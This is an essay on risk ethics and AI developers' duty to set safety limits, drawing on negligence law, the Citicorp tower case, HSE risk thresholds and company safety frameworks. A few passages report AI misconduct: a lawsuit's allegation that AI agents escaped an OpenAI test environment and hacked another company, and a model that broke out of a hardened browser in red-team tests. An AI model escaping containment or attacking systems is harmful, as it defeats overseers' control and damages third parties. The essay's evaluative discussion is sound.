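In later work, Douglas argued that values may affect how much evidence a person demands but may not stand in for evidence. An AI company may decide that a delay would be costly and so accept slightly weaker evidence of safety, provided it says so, but it may not treat its need for revenue as a reason to believe that the model is safe. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these a company has done, which is a good reason for companies to set their pass marks before they see the results.

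### What negligence law expects when no statute applies

American courts have long dealt with defendants who had no specific rule to follow. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that, under a leading summary of American tort law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a duty of reasonable care. The duty applies even if no legislature anticipated the danger. The level of caution it requires is called the standard of care.

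*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, is the best-known ruling on whether a defendant can meet this standard by doing what everybody else in the industry does. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. A government weather station had broadcast warnings twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, but the masters of the two tugs missed the warnings because their radios did not work. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

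The owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that an industry is never allowed to set its own tests. Courts decide what is required in the end, and some precautions matter so much that a defendant can't excuse omitting them by showing that everybody else did too. A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, so the tugs should have had one. A federal statute on ships' radios concerned transmitters for calling for help, and Hand thought it had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver.

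Hand's famous sentence goes further than the case required. He found no settled custom, since one company supplied radios and the others left it to their crews. Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a summary for law students, adds that trial witnesses described radio use as almost universal. The two tugs were therefore closer to being careless exceptions than typical of a careless industry. Hand wrote that when some operators think a device is necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack".

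The narrower point is more useful for AI because if one developer shows that a safeguard is cheap and works, its rivals will find it hard to argue in court that they couldn't reasonably be expected to use it. This gives legal force to something like De George's state-of-the-art floor. It also lets a careful company raise the standard for others without a new law.

Courts have sometimes gone as far as Hand's sentence suggests. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court heard the case of a young woman who had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for it, because the disease is rare at that age. The court still held her doctors negligent, because the test was simple and harmless. The ruling is unusual, since courts normally let doctors' customs define proper care. AI developers have no comparable tradition of licensing and training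 that would persuade a judge to defer to them.

Hand later offered a rule for deciding which precautions are reasonable, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). In that case, a barge had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker's propeller and sunk with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse. Keeping someone on board during working hours would have cost little, so the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

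Here is an invented example for AI. A company believes that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $100 million. A precaution costing $20 million would halve the chance, and so save $50 million in expected loss. The saving is larger than the cost, so the company owes the precaution. The result changes quickly with the probability:

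| Chance of the harm without the precaution | Expected loss | Saving from halving the chance | Is the $20 million precaution owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| 1 in 2,500 | $40 million | $20 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $5 million | No |

Nobody can measure which row is correct. Harbour accidents are common enough to show roughly how often barges break loose, but a disaster that has never happened has no record. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten on its probability, which is enough to reverse the answer. Hand knew that his formula had this weakness even for ordinary accidents. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (Hand, 1949), a case about a truck crash, he wrote that such estimates serve "only to center attention upon which one of the factors may be determinative". For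 AI that factor is usually the probability. A company can still use the formula by working out the break-even probability, here 1 in 2,500, and asking whether it is confident that the true chance is lower. If not, it should take the precaution.

The threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make a company take a precaution. Suppose the company in the example could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. The precaution would then save the company only $5 million in expected damages, a tenth of what it would save society, so a company that cared only about its own losses would not spend the $20 million. Insurance could close some of this gap. But according to Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a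 catastrophic AI incident.

Victims would also have to prove their case. Mukherjee and Chang point out that this is harder when an AI system plans and acts by itself, because it is less clear that a person caused the harm or could have foreseen it. They suggest that courts treat the safeguards built into the system as evidence of how careful its makers were. This would help victims, but only if there is still someone to bring a claim and someone to answer it. For the largest harms, the standard of care is more useful for guiding developers beforehand than for holding anyone liable afterwards.

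### LeMessurier and the Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier, a structural engineer, faced a danger that the building code did not cover. In 1977 the bank Citicorp opened a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that he had designed. A church occupied one corner of the site, so he stood the tower on four huge columns, one at the middle of each side, instead of at the corners. He calculated the effect of wind blowing straight at each face, as New York's code required, but the code did not require him to consider wind blowing diagonally at a corner.

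In 1978, after a student asked about the unusual columns, LeMessurier did the diagonal calculation and found that such winds increased the force in some braces by 40%. He had also learned that the builders had bolted joints he had designed to be welded. The load on the bolts rose by much more than 40%, because the building's weight pressed the joints together and the bolts had to resist only the part of the wind's pull that exceeded the weight. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts hold 25. If the wind's pull rises to 140, they must hold 65, which is 160% more.

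LeMessurier consulted a wind-tunnel specialist, Alan Davenport, and concluded that every year there was about a 1-in-16 chance of a storm that could bring the tower down, assuming the storm also cut the power to a device that steadied the building. He considered saying nothing, but then told the architect, the insurers and the bank, and proposed a repair. Citicorp agreed, and over the next two months welders worked at night to attach steel plates over the joints.

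He treated the law as a minimum. No inspector would have caught the problem, and he could truthfully have said that the design met the code's wind requirements. He also did what De George asks of engineers when he took his private risk judgement to the building's owners and had another expert check it, instead of acting alone.

LeMessurier did not tell the people who lived and worked nearby. City officials and the Red Cross drew up plans to evacuate the neighbourhood if a storm approached, but the public heard only that the bank was strengthening the building as a precaution. A newspaper strike helped keep the story quiet. In early September Hurricane Ella moved up the coast before it turned out to sea. The full story became public only in 1995, when Joe Morgenstern told it in *The New Yorker*. The secrecy may have prevented a panic, but it denied thousands of people the chance to stay away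 from a building that its engineer thought might fall on them. The architect Eugene Kremer later criticised LeMessurier for this, and argued that the secrecy had kept other engineers from learning about the flaw. I find both criticisms persuasive.

LeMessurier's calculation may also have been wrong. In 2019 researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, modelled a tower of the same shape using modern wind data. They found that diagonal winds strained the bracing no more than winds that hit a face directly. If they are right, the tower was safer than he believed, although the bolts were weaker than the welds he had specified.

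I don't think this makes the repair a mistake. If the true risk was a hundred times smaller than his estimate, the tower would still have had about a 3% chance of collapsing over fifty years, and the repair cost a few million dollars. A precaution can be justified even when the risk estimate is far too high, if the potential harm is large enough compared with the cost. Some AI precautions are like this, such as better security around a model's files. But if the decision is whether to withhold a model that would earn billions and help millions of people, an error that large could easily change the answer.

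### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They accuse the companies of something close to what LeMessurier would have done if he had kept the tower open for years while telling interviewers that it might fall. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

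In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. take much of their opening evidence from the defendants. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and a 2015 prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. They also describe real incidents, including one in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hacked another company. They argue that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

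These are allegations, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no court had ruled on them. But the warnings make it hard for a company whose chief executive has publicly described a catastrophe to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Testimony by the Ford engineer Harley Copp that top managers knew about the Pinto's tank mattered for the same reason.

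The quotations are weak estimates of risk, though. Amodei's 25% covers everything that might go wrong with AI, including what other companies and governments do. A court applying Hand's formula would need narrower numbers, such as the chance that Anthropic's next model causes a disaster and the amount by which stopping Anthropic would reduce the danger. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed. Even if a judge accepted that every executive was sincere, the quotations would not show which models are too dangerous to build.

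If the suit succeeds mainly because executives spoke openly, others will learn to say less. That would hurt the public, which cannot inspect unreleased models and relies partly on insiders for information about them. But a company can't expect much credit for candour if its warnings never change what it does. The more serious the risk it describes, the more it needs to explain what would make it stop.

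Judges may end up deciding part of this question for the companies. Florida asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Companies can also be sued for being too cautious, at least if they agree to it together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI down.

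### Can a company set a limit without claiming the right to decide for everyone?

The non-profits' complaint about self-regulation points to a serious objection, which is that nobody elected Anthropic or Google to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Publishing the limit they choose might even make things worse, because a private decision could then look like an official standard and give legislators an excuse to do nothing.

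A driver on a road with no speed limit has a similar problem. She has to choose a speed, and it ought to be safe for the people walking along the road. If she chooses 30 miles per hour, she does wrong if she then drives at 50 because she is late. But her choice binds only her. The pedestrians have not agreed to 30, and if she hits one at 28, she can't defend herself by saying she kept to her own limit. If the council later sets a limit of 20, she must slow down.

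A developer's duty to set a limit is likewise a duty to bind itself, and it gives the company no right to decide what risk others should accept. People have good grounds to blame a company that exceeds its own limit, and they can still say the limit was too high if the company stays within it. Campos and colleagues' advice to consult the public makes sense on this view, because people who will bear the risk may know of harms the company has overlooked and may object to a figure that looks reasonable to its staff.

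Critics could reply that this distinction makes little difference to the people at risk, who still bear whatever danger remains when the company releases the model. That is true, so keeping to a self-imposed limit can never be enough to justify a release. But without the limit, those people would bear at least as much danger and have no stated figure to dispute.

The company's power to change its mind is a bigger weakness. The driver can decide mid-trip that 50 is fine after all, and California's law likewise lets an AI company loosen its safety framework as long as it explains why. A limit barely constrains a company that can drop it whenever it becomes expensive. A company that takes the duty seriously would therefore make its limit hard to loosen, for instance by requiring the consent of people who don't profit from the release.

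## What makes a risk imposed on other people acceptable?

A developer that accepts a duty to limit its own risks still has to decide where to set the limit. Philosophers and safety regulators have proposed several ways to tell when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. These mostly lead to the same conclusions about everyday risks like driving, but to very different ones about the risk that worries people most in frontier AI, a very small chance of a disaster that kills a great many people.

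### Weighing expected benefit against expected harm

The simplest test is to multiply each possible benefit and harm by its probability, and allow the risk if the total benefit exceeds the total harm. Hand's negligence formula applies the same arithmetic to precautions. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) explains why this works well for common accidents. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Accidents are frequent enough for luck to average out, so the law will actually save about 100 people a year.

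Rare events don't average out in this way. Hansson compares a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 50 people with a 1-in-10 chance of killing one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, which favours the first option, but someone who faces the choice only once can't rely on the average. A government can reduce the problem by using the same rule for thousands of decisions, so that bad luck in one makes little difference to the total. But no number of good decisions elsewhere would make up for a nuclear war or the worst AI disasters.

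The test also permits sacrificing a few people for the sake of many. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking inside a chemical factory and only one repairman can fix it. If the manager sends him in, the repairman has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If the manager vents the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman in would result in fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 10). Many people would admire him for volunteering but think it wrong to order him in.

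Weighing total harm against total benefit ignores who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. On that basis, an AI company could justify putting a small group of people in serious danger to give a billion users a minor convenience.

### Asking for consent

The repairman's case suggests that the manager should have asked him. If consent were always necessary, though, almost nobody could do anything, a result Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". Every driver slightly raises pedestrians' risk of death, so any pedestrian could veto any driver. People could also veto their neighbours' coal heating, because it slightly raises their own health risks.

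The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a chance of harm violates a person's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, he found it unsatisfying to require consent only when the chance of harm exceeds some threshold, because in the tradition he was writing in, stealing even a pin from someone violates their rights. A theory that sets no minimum size for harms gives no obvious reason to set a minimum probability, so the threshold would need some other justification.

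Philosophers have also asked what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever gave the best average prospects. For an AI release, Rawls's rule would give great weight to whoever might end up worst off, while Harsanyi's would allow a small chance of disaster in return for large enough benefits. This approach therefore doesn't settle how cautious to be, because its answer depends on how cautious we assume those people are.

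Actual consent still matters where a company can get it. A business that chooses to test an unreliable AI agent on its own files has accepted a risk that its customers have not.

### Compensating the people who are hurt

A company that can't ask everyone's permission beforehand could promise to pay anyone who is hurt. Most countries already have a similar system for drivers, who must carry insurance so that there is money to pay victims.

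A company can't compensate people who have died, and to compensate anyone else it has to know whom to pay. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1% to 1.5%. About fifteen of them fall ill, of whom about ten would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. AI could easily create the same problem. If AI tools increased the number of successful frauds by half, a third of the victims would have been defrauded because of AI, and most of them couldn't prove it.

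A company might not have enough money to compensate people for the largest harms, as Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry suggests. Payment also shouldn't be enough to make a risk acceptable, because that would let a rich company buy the right to endanger anyone. It is better to treat compensation as something people are owed when an otherwise justified risk goes wrong.

### Sharing risks and benefits fairly

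Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. The right can't be absolute, so he looks for when it can be overridden. Allowing any risk whose total benefits outweigh it would bring back the repairman's problem. But driving would again be banned if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip.

Hansson's solution is to consider exchanges of risk, such as when I let you drive near me and you let me drive near you. The risks can also differ, as when I live near a factory that makes things for you and you live near one that makes things for me. But if these exchanges only had to benefit everyone involved, a society could give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires fairness. The rule he arrives at, which he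 calls preliminary, is that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Ross and Athanassoulis point out in *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking* that a driver endangers many more people than someone who plays one round of Russian roulette with a stranger's life. They think driving, unlike roulette, can still be acceptable because it has a worthwhile purpose, is a routine part of life, spreads its risks widely, and mostly endangers people who take part in the system themselves. Frontier AI has worthwhile purposes, but the other conditions are harder to meet. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would be as exposed to a global catastrophe as an AI company's largest shareholder, but would have received far less in return.

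Hansson's rule is hard to apply because it concerns whole systems, while a developer has to decide about one release. A company could argue that AI will eventually cure diseases for everyone, and use this to justify a release that adds risk and has little benefit. To prevent this, the company should have to show that the release itself makes the system better for the people it exposes to risk. The company would then need to decide what a fair share is, which Hansson leaves open.

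### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare individual complaints rather than adding them together. If the strength of a complaint depends on the person's risk before the outcome is known, the repairman's 90% chance of death outweighs each neighbour's 0.1% chance, and the number of neighbours makes no difference.

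But contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a government wants to vaccinate ten million people against an illness that would give each of them several painful weeks. The vaccine works, but it kills one person in a million. Beforehand, the vaccine is worth the risk for everyone, so nobody has a strong complaint. Afterwards, about ten people are dead, and each has lost far more than anyone would have lost by being ill.

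The *ex post* view, that we should judge a risk by its outcome, therefore seems to forbid the vaccine. It also seems to forbid roads, power grids and almost anything else that millions of people use, since somebody will nearly always die as a result. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view against recent critics but accepts that the view needs an answer to this problem.

The *ex ante* view, which judges a risk by people's prospects beforehand, makes its acceptability depend on not knowing who will be harmed. Suppose a blood test could identify the ten people whom the vaccine would kill. They would then have an overwhelming complaint against receiving it, and the government would have to exempt them. It would be strange if the government could avoid the complaint by choosing not to develop the test. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another objection, that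 the ex ante view can't explain why victims of risky but useful practices should be compensated. If the risk was fully justified to them beforehand, it is hard to see why anyone would owe them anything after they were harmed.

A third version, which *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends, discounts complaints by the objective risk instead of by what people know. If the vaccine kills only people with a certain gene, those people were always almost certain to die from it, even though nobody knew who they were. This could matter a great deal for AI, because when a company estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw, the number mostly reflects the company's ignorance. The model either has the flaw or doesn't. On the objective view, the company may not be able to treat people's complaints as tiny just because its estimate is. But it can't tell how strong the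 complaints are without knowing whether the model has the flaw.

### New technology as a social experiment

All these tests are easier to apply when someone knows the risks. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued that engineers often don't know them, and that engineering is therefore a kind of experiment on society. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers had tested air bags with crash dummies of many sizes before they became common in cars around 1990, but the bags still caused a considerable number of mostly minor injuries. Engineers then studied real accidents and made the bags much safer.

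Medical researchers need informed consent from their subjects, and Martin and Schinzinger wanted something similar for technology. Where engineers can't identify everyone affected, they proposed publishing the information a rational person would need and asking a representative group to consent on the others' behalf. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, doubts that this works. If the group must be unanimous, any one member can again veto the technology, and if a majority is enough, the minority hasn't consented. For a new technology, the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. *Engineering Responsibility for Hazardous Technologies* (1987) offers a modest improvement by asking engineers to tell the public how much of their judgement goes beyond scientific knowledge.

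Van de Poel adapted the rules of three codes of research ethics, including the Nuremberg Code written after the Nazi experiments on prisoners, into sixteen conditions for introducing technology. Developers should first learn what they can in other ways, such as laboratory tests. They should then introduce the technology gradually, contain its risks as far as they reasonably can, monitor what happens, and be able and willing to stop. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and the people in it should have a say and be able to withdraw.

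An AI company can meet some of these conditions through the way it releases a model. It can start with a small group of users, watch for misuse and switch the model off if something goes wrong. It loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs itself but can't effectively withdraw one whose weights are public. The company can't meet other conditions however it releases the model. People can't opt out of the experiment if it gives criminals better hacking tools, and no American body is responsible for approving it.

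Van de Poel is wary of dwelling on unlikely disasters. He thinks the old fear that tiny self-copying robots would consume the planet drew attention away from more important problems with nanotechnology. His worry is reasonable for far-fetched stories, but learning by trial and error has the same weakness here as in Florman's account of accidents, because monitoring may detect an irreversible failure only when it is too late to stop it. Van de Poel's conditions work best for harms that start small, such as bad medical advice.

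### How a safety regulator turns these ideas into numbers

Regulators have to decide which risks are acceptable even though philosophers disagree. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety, described its method in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It distinguishes three kinds of criteria: everyone has a right to some minimum protection, precautions should be worth their cost, and companies should use state-of-the-art controls. The third is close to De George's floor. Each criterion is flawed when used alone. For example, a rule that always required state-of-the-art controls would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories.

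HSE combines the three. It treats the highest risks as unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Regulators usually don't ask companies to do more about the smallest risks. People may tolerate the risks in between for the sake of the benefits, provided companies keep reducing the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. "Tolerable" here means that society is willing to live with the risk, not that everyone would agree to it.

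In the middle region, a company has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than Hand's formula, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, mentions a suggested upper limit of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that ratio, a company whose risks are near the limit of the region might have to spend up to £10 to prevent £1 of expected harm.

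The main figures for deaths are these:

| Who is at risk | Yearly chance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | 1 in 1,000 | Usual upper limit of what is tolerable |
| A member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a risk imposed in society's wider interest |
| Either | 1 in a million | Below this, the risk is broadly acceptable |
| 50 or more people in one accident at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | Above this, the risk is intolerable |

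These are guidelines, and the limits on individual risk rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000 the death rate among British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit. The average yearly risk of dying from domestic gas was below one in a million, but HSE still took action against landlords who endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

The limit for multiple deaths came from a study of industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risks, and ministers decided that the risks would be barely tolerable after improvements. The limit is therefore based on a political judgement about one place, and HSE warned that it might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

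British regulators and companies have found the approach useful despite its imperfections. The nuclear regulator, ONR, still bases its decisions on tolerability. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry widely uses HSE's document, but, as their title suggests, it would be a mistake to copy the document's numbers without thinking.

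### A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths

Suppose a company estimates that releasing a model would create a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills one million people. The figures are invented. If the victims could be anyone among the world's eight billion people, each person's yearly risk of dying is

1/10,000 × 1,000,000/8,000,000,000 = 1/80,000,000.

That is one-eightieth of the highest individual risk considered broadly acceptable. Judged only by the risk to each individual, the release seems safer than most household appliances.

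The result is very different when one looks at all the deaths together. HSE's limit for one accident is 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. Its guidance for inspectors extended this limit to other numbers of deaths in inverse proportion, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50, and the limit becomes

1/5,000 × 50/1,000,000 = 1/100,000,000.

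The release would exceed this limit 10,000-fold. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the extended limit would allow an accident that killed at most 100 people.

This extension is illustrative. HSE never proposed its limit for AI, or for a million deaths, and a company could fairly object that a product used around the world should get a larger allowance than one chemical site. But an allowance 1,000 times larger would still leave this release ten times over the limit. The extended limit also gives no extra weight to large disasters, because the probability multiplied by the deaths always equals one death per century. A regulator who thought a million deaths at once were worse than a million separate deaths would set a stricter limit.

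The two results differ because the AI release spreads its danger over so many people. If 5,000 people live near a chemical plant at HSE's limit, and an accident would kill 50 of them at random, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000. That is 160 times the individual risk from the AI release, even though the release has 10,000 times as many expected deaths. A limit on individual risk protects each person from a large risk but does very little to stop a company from putting everyone in slight danger at once.

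The moral tests give similarly divided results. The release would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, although in most years it would cause none. HSE's guidance valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which would put the yearly cost at £165 million. The time a popular model saves its users could plausibly be worth more than that by itself, so the release could pass a test of expected benefit. It could also pass the ex ante contractualist test, since almost any benefit might outweigh a 1-in-80-million risk for a given person. If the disaster happened, though, a million people would have the strongest possible complaint. Few voters would be likely to approve the release if asked about the disaster instead of their personal odds.

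When a risk could kill a very large number of people at once, a developer should consider the total danger as well as the risk to each person. A million deaths in one event could overwhelm hospitals, governments and economies, and so harm the survivors. Even someone who rejects that argument should be uneasy about using expected benefit to justify such a risk, because no later run of good luck could offset the loss.

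### How proposals for AI deal with unknown probabilities

Unlike the company in the example, frontier AI developers usually don't know the probability. Most therefore use a model's abilities as a stand-in for the risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They set thresholds, such as whether a model gives someone trying to make a biological weapon "meaningful uplift", meaning real help beyond what the person already had. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that such phrases identify the right dangers but are too vague to enforce consistently.

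California's law quantifies catastrophic harm but not its probability, and company policies can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's policy, which defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy scored 0% on whether it stated a fully quantified risk tolerance, because it gave no probability for any specific risk.

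Raman and colleagues give the most practical advice on what to do without reliable probabilities. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. For weapons of mass destruction, they would set the threshold at the point where a model becomes substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals, rather than wait until the help becomes severe.

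This leaves a margin for mistakes in testing. Suppose a company decides that a model must not raise beginners' success at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 15 percentage points. A trial finds an increase of 10 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 18, and the upper end of that range is over the limit. In such a case, Raman and colleagues recommend testing more people to narrow the range. For at least some thresholds, they also advise against counting on safeguards that users can easily get around.

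Raman and colleagues suggest that a model that teaches beginners about chemical or biological weapons might pose a tolerable risk if its users had almost no chance of getting the materials. Without a reliable estimate of that chance, they would set the threshold as though the knowledge itself were dangerous. They also suggest being stricter where society has few defences, because it is usually quicker to patch software against a cyberattack than to build new protections against a pathogen.

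HSE's method offers a precedent for this. As the likelihood of an event becomes harder to estimate, its assessors put more emphasis on the consequences, and in the extreme case they assume that the event will happen. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, without needing to know exactly how many workers would fall ill, because exposure was so hard to control and the harm so severe.

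Taken too far, this approach would forbid anything for which someone could imagine a catastrophe. HSE limits it by expecting companies to deal with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, while giving more weight to unlikely events with serious consequences. AI developers need a similar limit, though they will disagree about which dangers are foreseeable. Caution can also lead to deaths, for example when a threshold delays a model useful for medical research, even if nobody can identify the people who would have lived.

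Raman and colleagues would let regulators weigh benefits against substantial risks, but not against intolerable ones, which they think no benefit can justify. They also don't think companies should set the limits alone, and cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set them. This fits Hansson's view that the people exposed to a risk are owed a justification, which they are unlikely to get from a company that profits from the risk and also sets the limit on it.

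### Where the criteria agree

A developer's own willingness to gamble has no weight under any of these tests. Even in an expected-benefit calculation, a stranger's death counts as much as the chief executive's. A founder's willingness to personally accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for a cure for cancer is a preference, and it does not show what risks other people should have to bear.

The tests also give the same result when a company could make a model much safer at little cost. Skipping the precaution lowers the expected benefit, gives everyone exposed a reasonable complaint, makes the sharing of risk less fair and fails HSE's requirement to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The same reasoning applies to how the company releases a model. If a slower or more restricted release would bring people nearly all of the benefits at a much lower risk, the company can't justify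 the wider release by any of these standards, even if it would do more good than harm.

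## What limits have AI companies set for themselves, and have they held?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework describing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to build or release without extra protection. None of the companies says in its framework how likely a disaster would have to be for it to stop. The limits have also changed. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause. That summer, OpenAI found that a new model might have crossed the company's highest threshold, but it stopped only part of the work.

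### Following one threshold through OpenAI's framework

A framework begins with a list of dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be listed, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided that political persuasion didn't meet these criteria and addresses it through its rules for users instead.

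Each danger has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing kind of attack significantly easier, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

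OpenAI then tests for these abilities, starting with automated tests. It chooses beforehand which scores will count as a warning. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Experts can investigate further if the results are unclear.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI managers appointed by the company's leadership. The committee advises on whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The committee can't block a decision by withholding its advice, but the board can reverse it.

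Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need when it wrote the framework, so it added a rule that it would "halt further development" until it had specified them.

The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it was. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since it might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did much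 better on this test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In sessions led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. So it never publicly reported having a Critical model with safeguards it considered inadequate, and it never announced a complete halt. In the meantime, it had paused the Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls and let other work continue.

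I think this limit partly held. OpenAI delayed a valuable product and published a finding it could have kept quiet. But readers of "halt further development" would probably have expected development to stop completely, and OpenAI worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed while it was already building one. OpenAI had written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way.

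The framework leaves open how often a Critical model must refuse harmful requests. In tests designed to trick it into helping hackers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further defences, such as software that watches for misuse and stops it. But without a required refusal rate, outsiders can't tell whether Astra's improvement is enough.

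### How the three frameworks compare

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's framework is older, but the company was still applying it to Astra in September.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thresholds measure | What a model can do, and how fast AI is progressing | What a model can do | What a model can do, and whether it has sped up AI progress |
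| Stated limit on the probability of harm | None | None | None |
| Who can accept the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | The chief executive or a designated person | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| If a rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards | No promise to delay | May lower its own safeguards, under conditions | May conclude that its own model adds little risk |

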